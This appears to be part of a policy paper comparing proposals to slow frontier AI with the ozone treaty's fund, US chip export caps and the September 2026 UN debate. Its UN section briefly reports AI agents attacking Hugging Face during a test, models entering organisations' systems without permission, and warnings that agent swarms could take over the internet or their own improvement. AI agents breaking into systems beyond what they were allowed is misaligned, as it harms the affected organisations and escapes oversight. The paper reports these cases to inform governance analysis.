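The Authority has still not finished its rules for commercial mining. In June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used a clause of the 1994 agreement to give the Authority two years to finish them, but it missed the deadline. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 American law, and The Metals Company applied for one within days. Since January 2026 the American ocean agency has let companies apply to explore and to mine at the same time. Some forty states now want a moratorium, a precautionary pause or a ban, mainly because mining could destroy deep-sea life that scientists have barely studied. They include Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Palau and Fiji, as well as four states that voted against the freeze of 1969: France, Britain, Canada and Malta. China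 and India, which hold exploration contracts, have not joined these states.

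## The ozone treaty: how money and time brought in China and India

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, called on poorer states to limit an industry that was already growing, whereas the seabed treaty had offered them a share of one that never started. China and India refused to join the Protocol until richer states agreed to pay for the change.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that firms used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. They rise to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and destroy it for decades. According to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010), rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people in 1987 but used 88% of its CFCs. That was more than twenty times as much per person as in other countries. But demand in poorer countries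 was rising quickly, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Forecasts suggested that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double world output from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the treaty.

### Why a ten-year delay was not enough

The 1987 text required rich members to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it. Under the original version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg per person could wait ten years before making the same cuts. Its use could rise in the meantime, but not above 0.3 kg per person.

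The delay gave these countries time, but it did not make the final limits equal, because each country would cut from its own starting level. A rich country that used 1 kg per person would come down to 0.5 kg. A developing country that had climbed to 0.3 kg would have to come down to 0.15 kg, 70% less than the rich country's limit. In 1990 a delegate from a developing country complained of such a 70% gap and said the quota was already forcing the country to turn investors away, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The 1987 treaty thus combined a grace period with a good deal of grandfathering, meaning limits based on past use. Members promised only to "facilitate" access to technology and the provision of subsidies, which was about as loose as Article IV of the NPT.

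China's ministries disagreed about joining the ozone treaty. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* reconstructs the argument from interviews with officials. The chemical ministry feared that imported substitutes would close newly opened plants, and the planning commission feared slower growth. The ministry in charge of refrigerator makers wanted to join because treaty members would not buy Chinese refrigerators that contained CFCs. The agencies eventually agreed that China should take part in the talks but stay out of the treaty until it guaranteed financial and technical help. In 1989 China proposed an international fund.

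India's objections were closer to the ones it had made to the NPT. Its officials thought the countries that had caused the damage should repair it, and some Indians called the treaty "green imperialism". India also feared having to buy substitutes that only Western firms could make. Compliance would also be difficult, because two-thirds of India's users were small or informal businesses and the government did not know how to find them all.

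### What members agreed in London

In June 1990 the members met in London and rewrote the treaty. Rich countries would end their use of CFCs by 2000, and developing countries would follow ten years later. This was stricter than the 1987 text but also more equal, because halving use would still have let the heaviest users use the most, while a full phase-out brought every country to zero. The treaty became a common ceiling, with more time for followers to comply.

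Rich members also agreed to pay into a Multilateral Fund, on top of their existing aid. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991–93, with up to $80 million more when other countries joined. The text did not list these countries, but the head of the UN's environment programme told the meeting that two of the states still outside had over a third of the world's people. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The United States would pay a quarter of the total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990).

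The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra amount a business spends because it no longer uses CFCs. Members drew up a list of these costs that included new equipment, patents, retraining and, for a limited period, more expensive chemicals. Any savings from the new process are subtracted from the claim.

Seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on the committee that runs the fund. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. This prevents donors from imposing conditions that most recipients on the committee reject, and recipients from voting themselves money that most donors on it oppose.

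Technology was harder to settle. India wanted its factories to get the new processes outright, but Western manufacturers were spending heavily on them and wanted to protect their patents. Members promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes "under fair and most favourable conditions". This promise didn't require companies to sell their technology, so it was weaker than the original seabed treaty, which made such sales compulsory.

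A revised Article 5 acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. A country that received too little could formally report that it could not meet its limits, and the other members could not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the case. The NPT, by contrast, does not let a state without nuclear weapons suspend its promise not to acquire them if the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

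The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. They were also to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and stop importing those products from non-members. These restrictions threatened both China's exports and its CFC supply, since it wanted to sell refrigerators abroad and, Zhao and Ortolano report, imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991.

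### Who joined, and whether the money came

China and India said at the London meeting that they would seek approval to join. India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. When China confirmed its decision, the members raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. The increase was half of the reserve.

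Pfluger concludes that China and India joined mainly because of the payments, backed by the threat of trade sanctions. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't separate the two causes, because the first trade ban took effect the same year members agreed on the fund. Some twenty developing countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Kenya, also joined before the fund existed. The payments mattered most for China and India, whose future output could have undone everyone else's cuts. Both countries' size gave them bargaining power that Kenya did not have.

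According to the Multilateral Fund, its budget rose to $510 million for 1994–96. But the money did not always arrive on time, and at the end of 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Some specialists suspected that donors had slowed their payments once developing countries joined. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that India had expected about $2 billion for its whole phase-out and had received just over $10 million by mid-1995. Chinese officials feared that donors would lose interest, so they tried to finish China's phase-out early, while there was still money to claim.

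Donors did keep paying, and approved spending has since passed $4 billion. The fund now also pays for cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, replacement gases that don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Its budget for 2024–26 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–29, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported in November that members had approved $695 million. If that figure is right, the budget will fall by more than a quarter, and China's old fear was reasonable.

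The effect on CFCs was large but slow to appear. In the mid-1990s China used roughly 58,000 tonnes of CFCs a year and India nearly 7,000. China's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals was 65% above its own target in 1996, and a year later the country accounted for 30% of world consumption, partly because rich countries had stopped. China then met the treaty's first binding limit, a freeze in 1999. It ended ordinary CFC production in 2007 and India did so in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline. Worldwide, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press.

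### How a factory got paid

Suppose a Chinese refrigerator factory used CFCs both as a coolant and to blow its insulating foam. With invented but plausible figures, its claim might look like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment for the new coolant and foam | $1.5 million |
| Patents, redesign and retraining | $0.3 million |
| More expensive chemicals during the transition | $0.4 million |
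| Savings from the new process | −$0.2 million |
| Grant | $2.0 million |

The factory would give up its CFC equipment and keep its output and customers. If the owner also wanted to double production, the owner would pay for the extra capacity. The fund's committee had to approve the claim because it was above $500,000. The World Bank or one of three UN agencies would then manage the project, and Chinese officials would inspect the finished plant before it opened.

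Inspections were often the weak part of the programme in China. Zhao and Ortolano found that until 1997 China's environment agency kept its local offices out of the programme, although they normally enforced its rules. Some local officials first heard of a project when they were asked to certify it. One office refused and held up a finished plant for six months. The central agencies had too few staff to check whether completed projects met their goals, and industrial ministries had reason to overstate CFC use because higher figures could bring more money. More than 1,000 small foam makers received nothing, and many had never heard of the fund.

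China later moved to plans for whole industries, starting in 1998 with the chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The committee released money each year only if the industry had met that year's target. In 2013 the committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end production of HCFCs, the gases that had first replaced CFCs, by 2030. The deal, described in ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013), also required China to retire unused factory capacity so that idle plants could not start up later.

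### What AI shares with ozone, and what it lacks

AI is most like ozone in the room it leaves for trade penalties. A few firms supply the advanced chips and the machines that make them, so a country shut out of that trade would struggle to build large models. But when China and India were deciding whether to join the ozone treaty, its members already accounted for over 90% of the production and use of the chemicals, so a country outside it had almost nobody left to trade with. An AI treaty without the United States would leave out the leading supplier. Trade penalties can push lagging states into an agreement that the leaders have already joined, but they are unlikely to bring in the leaders.

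AI has only partial substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but during a pause existing models would cover only some needs, and nothing would replace what a more capable model might have done. The ozone treaty suggests how much substitutes matter. China stayed out of its 1992 amendment for about a decade, largely because Chinese farmers relied on a pesticide called methyl bromide and officials doubted that the alternatives would work in local conditions. It held back even though it was already a member of the treaty and could get more money for trials only by ratifying the amendment.

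Substitutes also left the leaders with less to lose, because Western chemical companies could sell the replacements. A limit on frontier models would stop leading AI firms from selling their next product, and they would have no obvious replacement to sell instead.

The damage from CFCs was also much easier to measure than the danger from AI. By 1990 scientists had recorded the hole over Antarctica and an ozone decline of nearly 0.5% a year at stations in central Europe and Canada. Air measurements can also be used to check what governments report, and they currently show a different amount of one gas, HFC-23, from what countries declare. Some AI accidents have been documented, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but there is no agreed measure of how close the world is to a disaster. Inspectors could count chips and large data centres, but countries can't detect a secret training run by sampling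 the air.

The most serious difference is probably that no state's military or political standing depended on making CFCs. In the earlier test, V, the value of catching up, was close to zero, so the decision turned on G, the growth forgone, which engineers could estimate factory by factory. The fund worked well because it paid for something with a price. India's fear of depending on foreign chemicals came closest to a worry about rank, and the loose promise on technology was enough to overcome it. A government that sees its own frontier model as a source of security has no similar way to calculate the cost of giving it up, and it may doubt that any payment would make up for the loss.

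The ten-year delay would also be hard to copy. Ozone loss builds up gradually, so the extra years of Chinese and Indian production did limited harm, and the leaders could tolerate China becoming the world's largest producer of CFCs. With AI, a follower that kept building for ten years might overtake leaders that had stopped. If the danger comes from the first system to pass some level of capability, one exempt country could be enough to cause the disaster. A grace period would be safer if it let followers advance to the common limit but no further.

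## The American chip caps of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It capped how much computing power most countries could import as advanced AI chips through 2027, but set no cap for the United States, the heaviest user of these chips. This made it a limit on followers, in the terms used earlier, unlike the ozone treaty, which made the heaviest users of CFCs cut first.

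Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the framework two days earlier. No country used up its quota. The case can therefore show how governments responded to the prospect of a cap, but not how they behaved under one.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by arguing that advanced models could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. This argument concerns who gets advanced models rather than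 how fast anyone builds them, so American laboratories could still train models of any size at home.

### Three groups of countries

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the members of each group:

- The United States and 18 partners could import chips without a cap. The partners were ten EU members, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
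- Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. They included China, Russia and Iran, but also very poor countries such as Haiti and South Sudan.
- Every other country got a quota. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* put their number at about 150.

The middle group included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. It also included 17 EU members, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Some of these, such as Poland and Estonia, were in NATO, so a military alliance with the United States did not guarantee a country a place in the top group.

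### What a national quota would buy

The quota in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) per country. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the conversion is:

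- 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip
- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) rounds this to 50,000. The quota counted processing power rather than the number of chips, so a country that bought Nvidia's later B200 would have reached the limit at about 22,000 chips.

In early 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis held about 200,000 H100-class chips. Poland's three-year quota would have let it buy a quarter of that number.

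Even so, 50,000 chips could have trained a very large model if Poland had put them all in one place. The framework's threshold for the most advanced models was 10²⁶ operations, and 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform that many in about 58 days. The quota would have let Poland approach the frontier of January 2025 but kept it there while the leaders moved on. If chip sales keep growing at their recent rate, a fixed quota's share of the market will fall to a sixth of its original level in two years.

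The quota was also the same for every country in the group, so it allowed one chip for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. India therefore had a much stronger practical reason to object than Malta. For most of the 150 countries, the limit was far above what they were likely to buy soon.

BIS would count the chips it licensed from the start of 2025 toward a country's quota and ignore earlier imports. It would normally approve applications until the country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards. BIS published no figures for later years because security needs and the industry were changing too quickly, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

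### Approved operators and their conditions

A country in the middle group could get more than 50,000 chips, but mostly through companies that Washington had approved.

| Route | Limit, in chips of the H100 class | Counts towards the national quota? |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 per buyer each year | No |
| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 per country through 2027, or 100,000 if its government signs an agreement | Yes |
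| Approved national operator | About 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| Approved global operator, based in the top group | 7% of the company's own AI computing power in any one country, and 25% in all countries outside the top group | No |

An American cloud company with a million chips could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's whole quota. It would also have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the Emirati company G42 as an example of a firm that could have applied to become a national operator.

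The limit on training probably mattered more for a country's rank than the limit on the number of chips. An approved operator needed permission to train the most advanced closed models in a middle-group country, or to rent computing power to a company based there to train one. Without permission, it could still run existing models, and could adapt one using up to a quarter of the computation used to train the original. So a country might have hosted 320,000 chips that mostly ran other countries' frontier models.

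The restriction did not cover open-weight models, or closed models weaker than the best open one, so the limit on countries behind the frontier would have risen whenever someone published a better open model. An approved operator could have helped a middle-group country match the best open model, but would have needed permission to help it go further.

Approved operators also had to meet detailed security conditions, including:

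- a yearly outside audit against an American government standard for cloud security
- server rooms without windows, and either roving guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time
- no dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from China
- reports on their chips twice a year, with a list of customers from national operators
- for national operators, a way to show that chips had not left the country, such as timing how long signals took to reach nearby servers

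American companies that wanted global approval faced most of the same conditions, so the rule was more even-handed on security than on the number of chips. The conditions would also have made powerful models harder to steal, which benefits everyone. But an American firm that built only in the United States did not need approval.

To double its country's quota, a government would have had to sign an agreement aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes leverage for such deals as one of the rule's three aims. Poland had faced no cap before the rule, so Washington was offering to return part of the access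 it had just taken away. Saudi Arabia and the UAE already needed American licences for advanced chips, so a quota with a presumption of approval might have made their supply more predictable.

### How European governments objected

The European Commission responded on the day of the announcement with *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, which said the EU should be able to buy American chips "without limitations". The two commissioners argued that Europe already cooperated closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity rather than a security risk. Their complaint was mainly that Washington was treating an ally as a place from which chips might leak.

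In the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the three ministers complained mainly of unequal treatment. They objected to their countries' exclusion from the top group and warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market, a problem that members of the European Parliament also raised. The EU lets goods and companies move freely between its members, but the framework would have put a computing quota on Estonia and none on Finland.

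The Baltic ministers also feared for their national AI industries, which is an objection about lost growth. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish research institute PISM, expected no noticeable effect on Poland in the short term, but possible harm later to its ability to develop advanced models. This fits the arithmetic above, since the quota was generous for 2025 and would have become tight only as the frontier moved.

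The Baltic ministers objected to their countries' place in the ranking, not to ranking countries at all, and the Commission also asked for an exemption. Neither proposed that the United States accept a cap as well, the kind of condition Trivedi had set for the nuclear powers.

European governments could raise these objections and still worry about AI risks. A minister could agree that advanced chips should not reach Russia but see no safety benefit in rationing them to Estonia. Under the earlier test, a limit on Estonia hardly lowers the chance of disaster and slightly lowers Estonia's chance of catching up. A cap that also bound the United States might lower the chance of disaster much more, and could raise Estonia's chance of catching up. The European statements therefore don't show how the same governments would vote on a cap for everyone. They also come from rich allies that expected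 to be in the top group, which India and Malaysia had less reason to expect.

Press commentary raised the broader lock-in objection. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule implied a two-tier world in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest, though its writer doubted the rule would work. Brookings, whose criticism also concerned American interests, said Washington would create an artificial scarcity of chips and then let a few American companies decide who received them.

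### From quotas to separate deals

On 13 May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the framework and promised a replacement. One of its stated reasons was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Allied complaints may therefore have contributed to the decision, but chip companies that stood to lose sales also protested, and the new administration had its own reasons to undo Biden's policies.

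While Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, the United States and the UAE announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, which would have been ten times as many in one year as the quota had allowed in three. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres. Deliveries came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, G42 and the Saudi state-backed Humain.

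Separate deals suited countries with money and energy to offer. Small, poor states had little to bargain with. The abandoned quota's one advantage for them was that it was a published number that did not depend on a relationship with the president.

Washington also began to promote the sale of complete American AI systems abroad. Trump's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, stated that wider use of American AI would help secure "continued technological dominance". The Commerce Department opened the resulting export programme that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The programme could give lagging states better AI sooner, but it would make them customers for American systems.

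### The November 2026 rule

The replacement came on 19 November 2026, in an interim rule that formally repealed most of the old framework. The new rule sets no national quotas. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that one of the rule's main targets is Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries instead of importing chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s.

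The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS said these five countries presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says licences were already required for about 40 countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the UAE also need licences, except in transactions that involve only approved companies.

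Buyers based in the United States need no licence in the five countries if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. Under the old framework, a Malaysian company could at least have expected approval until the country reached its quota.

The new rule leaves most of the old middle group alone, including the EU members that had protested, so it is a much narrower limit on followers than the one it replaced. It could widen, because BIS can add countries to the list, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Commerce has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule is already in force, though BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

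## The United Nations debate of September 2026 on slowing AI

The chip caps were an American decision, and other governments could only object to them. The General Assembly debate in September 2026 gave those governments a chance to say whether they wanted the leaders in AI to slow down. The Straits Times reported that 128 delegations raised AI in the debate, compared with five four years earlier.

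A series of break-ins had made the subject urgent. The best known was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission (MK, 2026, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer). AI agents also reportedly got into an Australian government health portal. Australia has no frontier developer, so it faces this kind of risk without controlling the source.

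### Amodei's plan and the American lead

In mid-September the head of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

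1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* reported that he wanted any global pacing to protect "the lead of the US and its allies", at least in the near term. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

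If the leaders want to keep their lead, how much they can slow down depends on how fast others advance. Suppose American firms are six months ahead of Chinese ones and slow to half speed, while the Chinese firms do not slow down. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. If chip restrictions slow the Chinese firms to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts two years. The plan therefore limits both leaders and followers, because slowing the followers lets the leaders slow down for longer.

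Amodei meant a lead over China, not over Kenya or Bangladesh. But restrictions aimed at China can also affect other countries, as the November chip rule affected Malaysia and Brazil. A government in the global South could reasonably read the essay as both a safety plan and a plan to keep the present order.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay published that November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and he still supported export controls. The most prominent advocate of pacing therefore did not seek a freeze on all development, though he wanted to keep restrictions that some lagging states already resent.

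The idea reached the UN within days of the first essay. Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September to call for "responsible pacing", according to Aguirre's (2026) *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter AI rules.

### What the Call for Control asks for

The day before Guterres spoke, Finland and Norway launched their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland makes three requests:

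- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before a model is deployed and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
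- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

The Call does not ask for a pause or a compute cap, so a company whose models passed the tests could develop the next one as fast as it liked. Testing before deployment would also do little about accidents that happen before a model is deployed, such as the Hugging Face attack, which took place during a test.

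The Call's clause on not widening the gap in access to AI's benefits addresses only part of the worry about lock-in. A country could have cheap access to a foreign model and still have no prospect of building its own. In terms of the earlier test, the clause covers B, the benefits a state gets, but not V, the value of catching up.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call creates no new agency or mandatory testing regime and does not define the thresholds. A News reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The IAEA's mandatory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, whereas evaluators under the Call would mostly examine the companies at the frontier. If American and Chinese companies let the evaluators in, this would reverse the NPT's inequality.

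The thresholds could bring the inequality back. If the institution takes several years to set up, the leaders may pass the first threshold before it opens. Followers would then be the first to trigger a meeting, unless the rules also applied to existing systems.

### Who signed

The 22 original signatories represented 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the states were European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

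The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. The Call stayed open for endorsement, and by 24 September press reports also listed France and Austria as supporters.

The original signatories included no Latin American or South Asian state, and only Kenya and South Africa from Africa. Most signatories were fairly rich. If exposure to risk and lack of control were enough to produce support, the poorest importers of AI should have been the most willing to sign, since they had no companies to test. The pattern may reflect whom the two Nordic governments approached more than what poorer states wanted, but either way the Call cannot represent the views of lagging states in general.

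### What other governments asked for

Other leaders spoke less about the speed of frontier development than about who would write the rules and who would benefit. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said, "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide," in one of the speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected. She backed a fund to build up poorer countries' AI capacity. Her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards that others had written.

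Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the point about rules most directly, saying that AI would affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Bangladesh concentrated on access, asking for technology transfer, training and affordable technology. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI, which would go further than the Call that his foreign minister had signed.

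Congo's speaker also linked AI infrastructure to the country's cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister called for more mineral processing and technological development in Africa. Cobalt is used mainly in batteries rather than chips, so it gives Congo limited leverage over AI developers. But both governments evidently wanted to bargain as suppliers as well as appeal for fairness.

Nigeria and Argentina were the most hostile to restrictions, for different reasons, neither of which depends on a country's rank in AI. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, acknowledged that AI could be used in war but stressed what it could do for health, education, farming and government. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to any government control of innovation, arguing that it gives some people power over what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the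 liability of companies that use AI agents.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made the argument about rank. He said that Pakistan took calls for pacing seriously, but that pacing should not let a few countries or companies control access to the technology. His support was conditional, much like Trivedi's position on the bomb in 1965. Pakistan's defence minister had made the same complaint a year earlier, warning that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*.

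#### BRICS and Ramaphosa's proposal

The eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, had met in New Delhi just before the General Assembly. Their declaration called AI an "immense opportunity" and said wider access to AI resources, along with safety and security, was essential to a fair future. It also listed risks such as cybercrime, disinformation and deepfakes, according to ITWeb. MK noted that it proposed no restraint on frontier development.

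In his speech, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa went further than the declaration. He backed Amodei's call for outside checks on AI companies and proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. This would help a lagging state even if states agreed no limit on AI, because governments now rely heavily on the companies' own reports to judge how dangerous a model is. An evaluator they trusted would help them estimate p₀, the chance of disaster, before deciding what to give up.

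But Ramaphosa also said that human governance should advance "as rapidly as artificial intelligence itself". That is a call for faster governance, and it leaves open whether AI should slow down if governance can't keep up.

South Africa and the UAE signed both the BRICS declaration and the Nordic Call within about ten days. The first calls for access and the second for testing. These demands are compatible, so a government can support both without deciding which it would choose if it had to.

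The table shows the positions. A dash means that the quoted remarks do not cover the point, though the government may have a view on it.

| State or group | Limits on leaders | Limits on followers | Shared benefits | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Call | Testing and outside evaluation | – | Expertise and evaluation for every region | Explore a new international one |
| Pakistan | Takes pacing seriously | Opposes "gatekeeping" | – | – |
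| Nigeria | Rejects a policy led by fear | – | Stresses health, education and farming | – |
| Türkiye | Signed the Call | – | – | A UN convention |
| DR Congo | – | – | A fund to build capacity | A say in writing standards |
| Barbados | – | – | – | Rules that every state can shape |
| Bangladesh | – | – | Technology transfer, training and affordable access | – |
| Argentina | Opposes regulation in advance | Same objection | – | – |
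| BRICS declaration | None | – | Wider access to AI resources | International cooperation |
| South Africa | Outside checks on companies | – | More processing and technology in Africa | Independent evaluation through BRICS |
| Brazil | – | Opposes monopolies | Wider access for developing countries | The UN as the main forum |

Brazil's row is based on its BRICS membership and its vote for a Russian resolution in November, described below. Brazil did not sign the Call at its launch.

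### Restraint, rank or a say in the rules?

The debate moderately supports the hypothesis that lagging states favour restraint. The Call's signatories and South Africa wanted outsiders to check the leading companies, and Pakistan was open to a slower pace. But the governments in the table supported supervision of these companies more readily than limits on what the companies could build, and none asked for a pause or a cap on computing power.

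Despite the word "gatekeeping", the speeches give only partial support to the hypothesis that states behind the frontier resist limits as a freeze on their rank. Pakistan stated that fear clearly, and India's insistence on national models is close to it. But Pakistan objected to control over other countries' access, which limits the countries that are behind. Nobody in the table said that restraining OpenAI or Anthropic would in itself harm those countries.

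The two hypotheses therefore conflict less in these speeches than in theory. A government can want those at the frontier supervised and its own access left alone, and Pakistan came close to saying so. It would face a harder choice over a common ceiling or a halt that also bound its own country. None of the leaders quoted said whether their government would accept either.

Neither hypothesis predicted how often governments would ask for a part in writing the rules. That role can have practical value as well as prestige. A state that helps set the thresholds can try to prevent a common ceiling from turning into a halt with grandfathering. A state with a vote over a benefit fund can make the money more likely to arrive. In the earlier test, a vote counts towards B and can also raise q, the chance that leaders keep their promises.

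A speech is better evidence of a state's views if the state gave up or risked something by making it. Kenya gave up nothing by asking for tests on companies that are almost all based abroad. Canada and the UAE risked slightly more, since each has a developer that tests might one day cover. All the signatories took the small risk of annoying Washington, as President Trump had called AI risks a "hoax" and rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. The Call is decent evidence that its signatories were worried, but it doesn't show how much growth or independence they would give up to reduce the danger.

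The speeches are better evidence of the conditions governments attach to their support than of how strong that support is. Diplomats have little reason to invent a worry about gatekeeping if their governments do not expect to face it. Governments with very different politics set the same condition, and it also appears in the Nordic text, so it is harder to dismiss as a bargaining tactic.

### The US–China dialogue from outside

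In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". No other pair of governments could do as much to reduce the risk, and other countries would benefit without giving anything up.

They also had no seat. Ten days earlier, Kumari (2026) had asked in *AI slow down*, published in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, whether the rest of the world would have a say if the two powers set the pace. Mottley's demand for rules open to every state points to the same difficulty, although she made it before the announcement. Araújo Castro had complained of such an arrangement in Geneva, where the superpowers co-chaired the nuclear talks.

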